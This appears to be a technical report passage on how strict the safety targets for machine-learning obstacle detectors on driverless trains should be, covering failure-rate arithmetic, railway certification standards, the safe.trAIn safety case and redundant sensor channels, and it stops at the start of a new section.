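An event tree starts with an event, such as a car stuck on a crossing, and branches at each point where things can go well or badly. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome. In an invented example, an obstacle that requires a stop appears once every 10,000 hours, the detector misses 1% of these obstacles, 80% of the misses end in a collision and half of the collisions kill someone. The result is 4 × 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per hour. To set a target for the detector's failure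 rate, analysts work backwards from the accident rate they will accept.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. If obstacles in this example are three times as frequent as assumed, and the detector's misses occur mostly where trains run fastest, so that nearly every collision is fatal, the accident rate rises about sixfold. Errors in a few more inputs can push the total error past a factor of ten, which is enough to change the SIL. Meller and colleagues give no branch probabilities where they state the 1% target, so readers cannot check how sensitive the target is to them.

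Meller and colleagues also support the figure with a 1993 dissertation by Hinzen, which puts a train driver's error probability at 1%, and with the ATO-RISK project, which they say confirmed SIL 2. Neither is strong independent support. Hinzen's figure describes human error in general terms, and the later studies of obstacle encounters give very different numbers for drivers. ATO-RISK was led by Siemens Mobility, the company for which Meller and colleagues wrote their report. TÜV Rheinland was a partner, but Röhrig, writing for TÜV Rheinland, considers the project's obstacle results only partly applicable. He also found safe.trAIn's argument for its acceptance criteria and thresholds not yet convincing.

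The claim that obstacles are rare needs particular care because safe.trAIn protects two groups. By the survey's figures, a train in service for 5,000 hours a year would meet another train or a dangerous object about once in three years, which fits the project's assumption. But it would have a collision or near miss with a person about once a year, and with any kind of obstacle about two and a half times a year. For people on the track, the on-demand scale is therefore at the limit of what IEC 61508 permits, even on an average line. The survey is too rough to refute the project's analyses, and Serbian lines may differ from German ones, but a proposer would need figures for the particular line before adopting the same target.

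The failure rate also depends on whether one counts pictures or encounters. Meller and colleagues define the probability of failure on demand as 1 − recall, where recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Developers often calculate recall per picture, but a demand is a whole encounter. If the detector missed a person in 20% of pictures, independently each time, it would miss the person in ten successive pictures only once in ten million encounters. But the errors are not independent. If a dark coat hides someone from the network in one picture, it will probably do so in the next nine. The miss rate per encounter could then be close to 20%.

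The claimed failure rate therefore has to be per encounter. A developer cannot claim a rate of 1% just because a network finds 99% of the people in a set of pictures.

### Why do others ask for SIL 3 or SIL 4?

The Bremen freight-train studies, which include *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, assume SIL 3, so the hazard rate has to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the detector can miss no more than 0.1% of obstacles, a tenth of the 1% that safe.trAIn allows. At one obstacle in 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.01%. At one obstacle in 100,000 hours, a detector that misses 1% would just reach the boundary of SIL 3. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often a train meets an obstacle.

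The demand for SIL 4 usually comes from treating obstacle detection like signalling. Railways build interlockings (the equipment that prevents conflicting routes) and train protection to this level because a failure can send two full trains towards each other. The EU regulation applies a similar standard in explicit risk estimation. If the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

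By this criterion, a missed landslip in front of a passenger train suggests SIL 4, and a missed person on the track suggests roughly SIL 3. But the result depends on how "directly" is interpreted. A signal that wrongly shows green on a busy line can cause a collision within minutes, whereas an obstacle detector that would miss a landslip does no harm until there is one. Anyone who applies the strictest target to every hour of operation implicitly assumes that an obstacle is always present, or that nobody can show how rarely one is.

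The second assumption is defensible. Europe's Rail sets its levels for automatic driving functions after crediting existing safeguards, but it assumes that these safeguards are fully independent of the functions and makes them a precondition for safe operation. Obstacle rarity should be treated the same way. If a proposer uses it to lower the target, it becomes a condition of the safety case, and a new footpath across the line could invalidate the calculation.

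Even the same SIL can stand for different requirements. *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems* (Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe, 2024) also gives SIL 2 as the typical target, but for a system under continuous demand, where the SIL limits failures per hour rather than per encounter. The two versions of SIL 2 agree only if obstacles appear about once in 10,000 hours. On a suburban line where obstacles appear ten times as often, a detector that fails in 1% of encounters causes at least ten times as many hazardous events as the hourly version permits.

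Shubinsky and colleagues report that shunting requires only SIL 2 because the locomotives move slowly. However, they argue that future requirements should be close to SIL 3, or that railways should introduce an intermediate class, "SIL 2+", because the work is so demanding for the driver. A driver's workload is a good reason to automate shunting, but it has little bearing on how often the machine may fail.

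### How many false alarms are acceptable?

The detector also needs a limit on false alarms, because one that reported an obstacle in every picture would meet any limit on missed obstacles, but the train would never move. The limit that Tagiew adopts, one false emergency braking in 10,000 hours, is a reasonable starting point.

The limit of one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours is very strict, because at ten pictures a second the software processes 360 million pictures in that time. It may, however, miss one real obstacle in a hundred. A developer who has trouble meeting both limits would be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, because false alarms show up every week and missed obstacles perhaps once in several years.

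False alarms also belong in the safety calculation because emergency braking can hurt people. Suppose one false emergency stop in 1,000 causes a serious injury, for instance when a standing passenger falls. One false stop every 100 hours would then cause 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour, which is ten times the rate of missed obstacles in the basic example. One every 10,000 hours would cause 10⁻⁷ per hour.

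The ratio of false to real alarms will also affect the people who handle the stops. If a train meets one real obstacle in 10,000 hours and makes one false stop in 100 hours, only about one stop in a hundred has a real cause. A remote operator who has released 99 trains after finding nothing may look less carefully at the hundredth picture. At Tagiew's limit, about half of the stops would have a real cause.

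### Is the lower target justified or just convenient?

It is legitimate to take into account how rare obstacles are. A railway that ignored this would spend money on the detector that might save more lives if spent on fences or crossing barriers. Requiring SIL 4 for every obstacle detection function could also keep driverless trains off lines where a less reliable detector would already be safer than a tired driver at night.

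The lower target is convenient, though. Europe's Rail notes that the SIL strongly affects development processes, time and cost. Shubinsky and colleagues write that the development of automatic train operation showed that the dangerous failure rate would not fall below the SIL 2 threshold and that the prototypes could not be fully trusted without an operator. If engineers set the target at whatever the technology turns out to achieve, meeting it no longer shows that the system is safe enough.

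A 1% miss rate is also attractive to anyone who has to produce evidence because it is easier to test, but that does not justify accepting more deaths. Shubinsky and colleagues calculate that it would take over 100 years to observe a single dangerous failure at a SIL 2 hourly rate. About 300 independent, representative encounters without a miss would be enough to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than 1%.

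Röhrig reports that safe.trAIn's detector did not yet perform well enough in first tests for its intended use, so the project at least did not choose its target to fit a finished product. A limit of 1% per encounter is demanding for current equipment, even if it sounds lax compared with signalling failure rates.

A harder objection is that an hourly limit does not cap the risk to each person on the track. If the detector fails in 1% of encounters, each person faces that 1% risk, however rarely people are there. On a well-fenced line, the hourly calculation would even allow a detector that misses one person in ten. That would be as hard to defend after an accident as a detector that only matched an average driver. The proposer should therefore set both a maximum hourly failure rate and a maximum share of failures for each kind of encounter, and meet whichever is stricter.

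If road users come to expect automatic trains to stop for them, as Tiusanen and Öörni fear, more of them will cross in front of trains. A failure-rate target based on today's obstacle counts would then be too lenient, even if the detector worked as well as its developers had promised.

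## Why does the usual railway proof not fit a learned detector, and what can replace it?

The railway standards for showing that software meets its failure target assume that programmers wrote every instruction, but a neural network learns its behaviour from training images. The earlier steps of the proof stay the same, but it becomes difficult to show that the software does what those steps require.

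### What the railway standards require

Three European standards describe most of this work. EN 50126 divides a railway system's life into phases, from concept through risk analysis, design, testing and operation to scrapping, and requires evidence from each phase. EN 50129 sets the contents of the safety case. The technical part of the safety case must show, among other things, that the system works correctly when nothing is broken and stays safe when a component fails. EN 50716, the successor to EN 50128, lists techniques for software design, programming and testing, and grades each one for every SIL, with "not recommended" as the lowest grade.

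This approach suits rules such as the Dutch train's, under which it requests full service braking for an obstacle within 15 metres. An engineer can point to the line of code that compares the distance with 15. A tester can simulate obstacles at 14 and 16 metres, and an independent reviewer can read the line and check whether it is correct.

Röhrig concludes that EN 50126 and EN 50129 still apply unchanged to the train as a whole, even if some of its components learn from data. The conflict is with EN 50716, which advises against machine learning above Basic Integrity. The reason, given in an annex, is that there is plenty of research on checking such software but no generally accepted practice yet. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" by justifying it for the particular application. But the justification must also cover the many other requirements of the standard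 that a learned detector leaves unmet, including required activities and documents.

This conflict arises even in the easiest uses. The AutomatedTrain project limits its driverless runs to a defined area without level crossings, with no passengers aboard and a top speed of 40 km/h, according to *AutomatedTrain* (2025). The example train from the curve calculation stops from that speed in about 100 metres. Yet *Umfeldwahrnehmung* (2025), an article about the same project, says that without special additional measures the detector needs a concept suitable for SIL 1. That is the lowest level at which EN 50716 advises against machine learning.

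### Where a neural network breaks the method

Thomas and Conrad describe three problems, which they take from a 2021 paper on aircraft software by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel.

The first is traceability, the ability to follow each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A network consists of artificial neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and passes on the sum. Training sets the weights, often millions of them. No single weight stands for "detect a person lying down", so an engineer cannot point to where the network fulfils that requirement. The requirement may exist only as a collection of labelled pictures, and if nobody included a person lying down, a reader of the documents could not tell that the case was missing.

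Code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run, is also less useful for a network. In ordinary software, it exposes forgotten cases. If every test of the 15-metre rule uses an obstacle at 10 metres, a coverage tool shows that no test has run the code for obstacles further away. A network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so one randomly chosen picture can run nearly all the code. Coverage is equally high whether or not the network finds the person. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting how many neurons the tests activate, but Thomas and Conrad find no universally accepted measure.

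The remaining problem is verification by review, because a reviewer cannot tell from a network's weights what it will do. Tests on separate images can partly make up for this, so Thomas and Conrad consider the verification requirements at least partly achievable.

They also propose partial remedies. The micro-ODDs described earlier give developers small requirements that they can test one by one. Explanation methods estimate which parts of a network contributed to a result, and might then link each requirement to particular neurons. This would restore some traceability but would not solve the coverage problem. Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component treated this way to reach roughly Basic Integrity, or perhaps a first level of safety integrity. Most safety-critical uses need more, which engineers have to achieve through the way they combine several components.

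Failures found in tests can also be hard to correct. If a detector misses people crouching beside a signal post, developers have no single faulty rule to fix. They can add pictures of crouching people and train the network again, but this changes weights throughout the network and may make it miss people it used to find. Röhrig reports that the safe.trAIn team could not always correct the dangerous failures it found in tests. The team therefore added a "section 2½" to the technical safety report for these uncorrected failures and the uncertainty around them. The name fits because under EN 50129, section 2 covers correct functioning and section 3 covers the effects of faults, and an intact network that overlooks a person belongs in neither.

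### What standards from outside rail add

Other industries have written documents for this kind of failure. The table lists the three that matter most here.

| Document | Written for | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | A process for finding and reducing functional insufficiencies | How rarely a railway detector may fail |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Autonomous products in general, with examples mainly from cars | Detailed checklists for a safety case, including training data and machine learning | Pass marks for performance |
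| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | A life cycle for AI, from the choice of method and data to safety analysis and testing | The safety requirements that the AI must meet |

A railway can draw on these documents, but they are not yet recognised codes of practice in rail, so the proposer has to justify using them and the assessor has to accept the justification. Röhrig adds that the proposer would still have to show, for each application, that the chosen measures are effective enough for the required SIL. No document defines a set of AI measures that corresponds to, say, SIL 2. He also warns against copying acceptance criteria from driver assistance in cars, or from the European aviation regulator's guidance on AI that assists or works with people, because the detector on an unattended train has to replace the driver completely.

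The rail sector has little guidance of its own so far. Besides the ODD specification described earlier, safe.trAIn led to a German specification that defines AI terms for railways. Both help engineers and assessors understand each other, but neither explains how to prove that a detector is safe. DIN, which took part in the project, wrote in its final report of September 2025 that no concrete standards existed for AI-based perception. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) still finds no standardised route to certification for deep learning in rail.

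The reasons given in that survey are the networks' non-deterministic behaviour and limited interpretability. The first is doubtful for a detector whose weights stay fixed in service, since the same picture gives practically the same result every time. The hard part is predicting the result for an untested picture.

A project report from TU Chemnitz finds that the usual safety proofs take a long time for AI systems and, without operating experience, work only within very narrow limits, if at all. But a railway normally needs the proof before it may start operating. One way to collect evidence before then is to run the detector on trains that still have a driver, without letting it influence the brakes.

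### Does the EU AI Act fill the gap?

Slides from safe.trAIn call obstacle detection a high-risk application under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act's high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in a product requiring third-party assessment under certain EU laws, including the rail interoperability directive.

In the version adopted in 2024, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to rail products, so the Act does not require a separate AI certificate for trains. It amends the rail directive so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rail rules for AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers can therefore expect to meet them in future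 technical specifications for trains.

The requirements are too general to replace a railway standard. They include an appropriate level of robustness, for example, but no limit on how many people a detector may miss. Human oversight will also be difficult for a GoA4 train because a remote operator has so little time to react.

### Would freight trains and metros already pass?

Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska give the most optimistic answer in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022). They compared a train controller they had designed only on paper with UL 4600, and concluded that freight trains, metros and trams with this design could be certified on today's European networks, but high-speed passenger trains could not.

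Like the builders of the Dutch train, they confine learning to perception. A conventional program, which they call the kernel, decides when to brake and when to switch to degraded, remote or manual operation. They modelled it as a state machine, a complete list of the program's possible states and the conditions for moving between them. Because the kernel is fixed before approval, an assessor can check it under the existing railway standards. It handles only disruptions that its designers have specified in advance and hands over to a person in all others, which makes it easier to check but interrupts service more often. The networks are not allowed to learn in service, so developers retrain them as a maintenance task and evaluate them again before the train returns to work.

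This leaves the perception software to UL 4600, which requires the test pictures to cover every kind of object in the ODD. The software must not malfunction when it meets something else. A system that always fails for people in wheelchairs is unacceptable, even if its average performance is good. The system must also reach correct results for the right reasons. At the train doors, for instance, it should recognise a child by size and face, not by a doll the child is carrying.

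Haxthausen and colleagues consider all of this feasible, but only if a conventional perception channel works alongside the learned one. They say that a train relying on learned perception alone is "currently not certifiable", partly because railways have far fewer training images than the car industry. They did not quantify the remaining risk, so their work outlines a possible safety case but does not provide one.

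The second channel still leaves developers with the hardest part of the proof. According to Haxthausen and colleagues, they then only have to show that the learned channel is free of systematic errors, meaning errors that recur whenever the same conditions do. But Röhrig finds that a learned detector's errors are mainly systematic and that only targeted tests can uncover them. The second channel does make the consequences of such errors less severe.

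The limit of 120 km/h comes from a 2021 review of railway obstacle detection, and Haxthausen and colleagues knew of no experimental evidence for higher speeds. The limit therefore reflects the available evidence and could rise with better sensors. But it may be too high for present equipment. The example train needs about 830 metres to stop from 120 km/h on level track. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the project's detector did not reach its required range of 600 metres, and even that range would be enough only for about 100 km/h.

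A limit based on stopping distance would make more sense than one based on speed and train type. Haxthausen and colleagues include freight trains but exclude regional trains, even though a heavy freight train may need much more track to stop than a regional train at the same speed.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, which shares two of the three authors, repeats the claim for freight trains and metros. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* cites the same line of work but describes full certification under UL 4600 as "currently out of reach". Both can be right if the first describes what is possible in principle and the second describes what developers can show today. Thomas and Conrad's estimate for single learned components also falls short of the SIL 2 or SIL 3 that several of the proposed targets require.

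### How safe.trAIn builds its argument

The safe.trAIn project tried to build the missing part of the proof. Its safety case rests on five elements: suitable development processes, redundancy, an understanding of why the detector gives its results, tests, and monitoring in service. The team intended strength in one element to make up for weakness in another.

The project organised its evidence using a list of AI safety concerns. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) defines these as underlying issues specific to AI that may harm a system's safety. Developers select the concerns that apply to their system and break each one into concrete goals. For each goal, they write verifiable requirements, which a reviewer can mark as met or not met. They then measure, correct and measure again until every requirement is met.

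The project's list has 22 concerns. The table groups them by the phase or kind of evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer assign to them.

| Phase or kind of evidence | Concerns | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Inadequate ODD | Reviews and other evidence that the ODD is sufficiently complete |
| Reviews and documents during development | Poorly planned performance requirements, poor documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, poor model design | Review records, justified decisions |
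| Data preparation | Biased data, inaccurate labels, insufficient data, wrong division into training and test data | Data quality measurements |
| Training and checking the model | Over- or underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance and robustness tests |
| Integration | Integration issues | Established software practice |
| System testing | Hardware issues, operational data issues | Tests on the real computer and in the field |
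| Whole life cycle | Too little transparency for those affected | Records, user manual |
| Not shown as resolved | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | None sufficient |
| Set aside | Concept drift | An assumption that it does not apply |

The link to phases matters because early mistakes affect later phases. For example, wrong labels that go unnoticed during data preparation affect the training, the tests and every later result. Developers also have to renew much of the evidence each time they retrain the network, so the project automated many of the measurements. People still have to judge some of the results, and a program cannot do an expert review.

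The table shows that a method exists for most concerns, but not that the detector passed. For many of these concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer explain how a developer can provide the evidence, but they do not publish the thresholds or results for safe.trAIn.

### One concern from claim to evidence

Schnitzer and colleagues examine the concern about inaccurate labels for one component, the track detector. This network marks which pixels in a camera picture belong to the track. It learns from pictures in which people or software have already labeled the track, so wrong labels can teach it to mark the wrong pixels.

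Annotators may interpret even the word "track" differently. One may mark only the steel rails, while another marks the whole track bed. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore start with the labelling process and end with the finished labels.

| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A sound process produces the labels | The process follows quality guidelines | Guidelines and records |
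| | Annotators know the guidelines | A knowledge test |
| Developers have measured label accuracy and its effect | A person has checked more than x% of the labels | Inspection report |
| | Label errors change performance by no more than ε | Comparison of two trained models |
| Software finds wrong labels | Someone corrects or removes every picture below a set score | List of flagged pictures and what happened to them |

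For the comparison, developers train the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with labels they have deliberately made worse. They test both versions on separate pictures with accurate labels. The requirement is

|P(accurate) − P(inaccurate)| ≤ ε,

where P is the performance of each version and ε is the largest difference the team will accept. Performance here means intersection over union: the number of pixels that both the network and the correct label mark as track, divided by the number that either of them marks. If both mark 8,000 pixels and 7,000 of these coincide, the result is 7,000/9,000, or about 0.78. A perfect match gives 1.

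The chain is clear and an assessor can check each step. But the paper leaves x, ε and the score for flagged pictures as letters, so nobody can yet say whether the requirement is strict. Schnitzer and colleagues want a team of safety, AI and railway experts to set such values, and they do not claim the listed evidence would be enough.

A small difference in the average score can also hide a dangerous error. If annotators always leave a gap in the track where a person is standing, the network may learn to do the same. If the person covers 100 of 8,000 track pixels, the score drops only to about 0.99, yet the system may conclude that the person is not on the track. Schnitzer and colleagues recognise that such systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones, which networks often tolerate. The software check may not catch them, because it looks for labels that do not fit the pattern, and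 errors made consistently do fit it. The best protection is a person who understands why the pixels under someone's feet matter.

### What the project could not show

Four of the 22 concerns remained open, and they affect some of the others.

**Synthetic data** are pictures that developers create by simulation or by altering real ones. The project needed them because real pictures of people in front of trains are rare. Schnitzer and colleagues propose checking whether the network performs about equally well on real and synthetic pictures, and whether its neurons respond similarly to both. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not show that the differences between real and synthetic pictures were harmless, and they know of no publication that has. This also weakens the evidence on robustness, because the proposed robustness tests use altered pictures to imitate poor light or bad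 weather, and a network that copes with artificial fog may still fail in real fog.

**Corner cases** require a method for finding them, and the project had none, as noted in the discussion of the ODD. A train in service would also need a reliable way to recognise scenes unlike anything in the training data.

**Uncertainty** has several sources. A figure in fog may be too blurred for anyone to identify, the network may have seen too few wheelchairs in training, or the train may be operating outside the conditions it was designed for. Zeller and Schnitzer say that the project did not address this concern. The safe.trAIn slides mention a partial implementation in which detectors pass on an estimate of their uncertainty, but this is far from showing that the estimate is reliable.

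**Data drift** means the camera images the detector receives change after approval, for example because trees grow or a new camera shows colours differently. Methods for monitoring drift exist, but the project had not applied them to its detector.

The team set aside concept drift, in which the right answer for the same picture changes. Zeller and Schnitzer argue that the obstacles will not change significantly, since humans will not evolve during the life of a train. This is convincing for the human body, but the right answer also depends on the operator's rules. If an operator decides that trains must now stop for large branches they used to push aside, the same picture requires a different response. Assuming no concept drift is acceptable if the safety case states the assumption and someone checks it whenever the rules change.

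The project also excluded deliberate attacks on the network, such as patterns designed to fool it. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, such attacks were rated extremely unlikely in the risk analysis, and even researchers dispute the benefit of testing for them. Haxthausen and colleagues, however, say that designers must consider malicious attacks. Their view is safer for a train in public service, because the likelihood of sabotage can change quickly and is weak evidence of how well the detector would resist it.

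### What did the assessors think?

Two testing organisations, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, examined the sample safety case. Both were project partners, so their criticism is more credible than their praise.

Röhrig, writing for TÜV Rheinland, considers the basic method promising but the safety case unconvincing in many respects. The team had not fully shown that its measures worked. It had used coloured maps to highlight which parts of a picture influenced the network, but the meaning of these maps depends heavily on who interprets them. The tests were also too limited to show that the measured error rate would hold in real operation. These gaps arose partly because test data arrived late, so the finished safety case was available only near the end of the project, even after a three-month extension.

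Both assessors also point to the software tools. In ordinary development, tools translate a function that a programmer has written, whereas in machine learning the training tools create the function from examples. TÜV NORD warns that errors these tools introduce into the product are harder to find. The project did not examine whether its tools were trustworthy, which is a large omission because a fault in a widely used training program could affect several detectors that otherwise look independent.

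Assessors of conventional software largely check whether the developer has followed the rules, but both organisations expect assessing a learned detector to require more individual expert judgement. Röhrig notes that the result depends strongly on the assessor's expertise. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same train. Published thresholds and examples of accepted arguments would reduce this problem, but Röhrig considers safe.trAIn's procedure too specific to transfer easily to other applications.

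### Does resolving the list prove that the detector meets its target?

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that dealing with the concerns gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. Two detectors could have equally good labels, documents and training curves, while one misses 0.5% of people and the other 5%. With a target of missing at most 1%, only the first would be acceptable.

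The list may also be incomplete, since it reflects the problems researchers already know. Schnitzer and colleagues expect developers to add new ones. But a longer list is not necessarily more convincing. Zeller and Schnitzer point to an earlier safety case for automatic emergency braking in cars. It became huge despite a very narrow ODD, and they still could not tell whether it was complete.

Combining many convincing claims also does not produce an equally convincing argument. If each of 22 independent claims had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about 32%. This figure is only an illustration, because real claims are neither independent nor equally important. But it supports Thomas and Conrad's advice to state how uncertain each argument is and use that information during development, while the team can still change the design.

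Showing that the detector meets the target requires measuring its failure rate per encounter, and that measurement is credible only if the concerns have been addressed. If a test includes 1,000 people on the track, for example, annotators might overlook 20 in dark coats, and the detector might miss only those 20. The miss rate is then calculated from the 980 labelled people and comes out as zero, although the true rate is 2%, twice what safe.trAIn allows. Similarly, if pictures of the same person on the same day appear in both the training and the test data, the network may do well only because it has memorized them.

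## Can several imperfect detectors together be safe enough?

A single learned component probably cannot meet the stricter targets. Designers therefore combine several detectors, called channels, so that one can detect an obstacle that another misses. A channel usually consists of a sensor and the software that interprets its data.

Combining different kinds of sensor helps because they have different weaknesses. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) distinguishes three stages at which a system can combine their output: as raw data, as features that software has extracted from the data, or as finished decisions. Merging raw data may reveal an object too faint for either sensor to detect alone. Merging only decisions loses this advantage, but the channels can stay separate until the last step, so it is easier to argue that they will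 not fail together.

### Which reports should stop the train?

A system that merges decisions needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose each channel misses 5% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 1% of empty track sections, and the channels' errors are independent. The table shows what five rules would achieve.

| Channels | The train stops if | Obstacles missed | Empty sections with a false alarm |
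|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The channel reports an obstacle | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | Either channel reports one | 0.25% | 2% |
| 2 | Both channels report one | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| 3 | At least two channels report one | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| 3 | Any channel reports one | 0.0125% | 3% |

A majority vote among three channels misses fewer obstacles and raises fewer false alarms than a single channel. But it misses nearly 60 times as many obstacles as a rule that stops the train whenever any channel reports one.

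*Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small test that shows the same trade-off. An infrared motion sensor alone detected every intrusion but produced 39 false triggers in 40 events. When the system also required confirmation from an ultrasonic distance sensor, the false triggers disappeared, but the detection rate fell to 85%. Weighing the sensors' confidence instead of requiring a definite detection from both raised the detection rate to 95%, still without false triggers. The remaining 5% miss rate is five times the 1% that safe.trAIn allows.

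### Six channels on a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska calculate whether a combination of cameras could be safe enough for an unattended freight train running at up to 120 km/h. Their design has three modules, each with two channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing.

A voter in each module applies three rules:

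- If either channel reports an obstacle, the module reports an obstacle.
- If both channels report an obstacle at different distances, the module uses the shorter distance.
- If the channels disagree for a longer period, the module also reports a fault.

The module therefore reports a clear track only if both channels do, which Gleirscher and colleagues call "two out of two". Another voter compares the three modules and brakes the train unless all three report a clear track.

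As long as the voters work, the train ignores an obstacle only if all six channels miss it. But a false alarm from any one channel will brake the train. In the earlier example, one camera channel caused three or four needless brakings an hour, so six such channels would cause about 22. Tagiew's limit of one false emergency braking in 10,000 hours would allow each channel only one in 60,000 hours. The calculated hazard rate covers only missed obstacles, so it does not show whether such a train could keep to a timetable.

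The conventional channel may also be hard to build. Slides from safe.trAIn state the assumption that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues allow two differently trained networks instead, but these are more likely to share weaknesses than a network and a conventional channel.

The calculation has five steps:

1. A fault tree starts with the hazard, a module that reports a clear track although an obstacle is present, and traces it back to possible causes. Either the channels disagree and a faulty voter ignores this, or both channels fail at once.
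2. Statistical tests estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle.
3. Another test checks whether the two channels fail independently.
4. A stochastic model combines these results into a failure probability for the module.
5. The final calculation combines the three modules.

The model in the fourth step is a Markov chain, a set of states with a rate for each move between them. It starts with either an obstacle or a degraded picture, such as one taken in dense fog. Each channel then senses the scene, interprets it and passes its result to the voter, which compares the two results. A model-checking program adds up the probabilities of all paths that end with the module wrongly reporting a clear track.

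Gleirscher and colleagues left the channels' error probabilities as variables so that others can insert better values later. In their model, the probability that a module fails is practically the product of its two channels' error probabilities, because sensor and voter faults contribute very little by comparison.

For their example, they assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested to them that neither kind of channel could get below 2% at the time. One module then misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or degraded conditions twice a day, which is 2/24 per hour. The hazard rate for one module is therefore about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs, but this slip does not affect the final result. For three modules, the hazard rate is

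(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times below the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour that the calculation uses as its target.

Some of the assumptions are cautious. Two demands a day is over 800 times the rate of one obstacle in 10,000 hours used in earlier examples, although it also includes degraded conditions. The calculation also allows only one chance to detect each obstacle. A revised version in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) sets the network's error probability at 5% per processing cycle, with ten cycles a second. A train approaching a visible obstacle would normally have many cycles to detect it.

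The result also depends on other assumptions. The hardware and conventional software must meet SIL 4, so that the model can leave out design faults in them. The SIL 3 target rests on the argument that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train one. Peleska and colleagues therefore require a driver to control or supervise trains carrying dangerous goods. Most importantly, the channels and modules must fail independently, because multiplying their error probabilities is valid only if they do.

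### What if the channels fail together?

Two channels that each miss 5% of obstacles jointly miss 0.25% if they fail independently. If 10% of each channel's misses instead have a shared cause that makes both channels miss the obstacle, that cause alone makes them jointly miss 0.5% of obstacles. Each channel also misses another 4.5% of obstacles independently, and these misses coincide for about 0.2% of obstacles, so the two channels jointly miss about 0.7%.

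A third channel with the same weakness lowers the total miss rate only to about 0.5%. It almost eliminates independent misses but doesn't reduce misses from the shared cause, so even ten channels would still miss 0.5%.

The freight train calculation is just as sensitive to shared causes. If 10% of each module's misses had a cause that also defeated the other two, the hazard rate would be at least (2/24) × 0.0016 × 0.1, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is over 100 times the limit and almost 40,000 times the published result. To stay within the limit at two demands a day, shared causes must defeat all six channels in no more than about one demand in 830,000. If demands came only once in 10,000 hours, a 10% share would be tolerable, but the margin would come from the rarity of obstacles rather than from the third module.

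Channels can fail together even if a fault in one never affects another, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose one obstacle in ten is encountered in fog, and each channel misses 1% of obstacles in clear air but 41% in fog, or 5% on average. Even if two channels fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss about 1.7% of all obstacles, nearly seven times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their averages. Adding a third such channel only lowers this to about 0.7%.

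If the railway excludes fog from the ODD and the train reliably recognises fog, two channels both miss the obstacle in only 0.01% of the remaining encounters. This restriction reduces misses far more than adding another channel would. The table lists some causes that can make several channels fail, with possible remedies.

| Shared cause | Why several channels fail | What could help |
|---|---|---|
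| Fog | It scatters the light that cameras and lidar need | Radar, or a lower speed as visibility falls |
| Low sun | It dazzles every camera facing the same way | Lidar or radar |
| Curve | A hillside hides the object from every sensor on the train | A trackside sensor or a lower speed |
| Shared training data | No network has learned to recognise the object | Separately collected data, or a channel that does not depend on object types |
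| Shared map | Every channel places the person on the wrong track | A separate check of where the track runs |

Gleirscher and colleagues accept that their design cannot prevent bad weather from affecting all the cameras, but they expect the cameras to detect it. In fog, successive pictures would look identical and contain no recognisable shapes, while pictures taken in snow or a sandstorm would look like random noise. At least one channel would then report a fault, and the train could make an emergency stop.

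This is plausible for dense fog. But in thinner fog, with 150 metres of visibility, the pictures still show rails, sleepers and signals moving past, so they are neither identical nor shapeless. The example train cannot stop within that distance from 80 km/h, so it would be in danger long before this test detected the fog. The train therefore also needs to measure how far it can see.

On a curve, the extra channel needs a different vantage point. *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a prototype from the SMART2 project with one detector on the train and two subsystems beside the track. All three sent their data to a cloud-based system for analysis. The team reports detecting obstacles, such as a bicycle on a level crossing and a fallen tree, at well over two kilometres on a 5-kilometre test stretch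 in Serbia.

A trackside sensor helps only if the train receives its report in time. If the train assumes the track is clear when it receives no report, a lost connection has the same effect as a missed obstacle. The train should slow down unless it regularly receives confirmation that the stretch its own sensors can't cover is clear.

### What evidence of independence would count?

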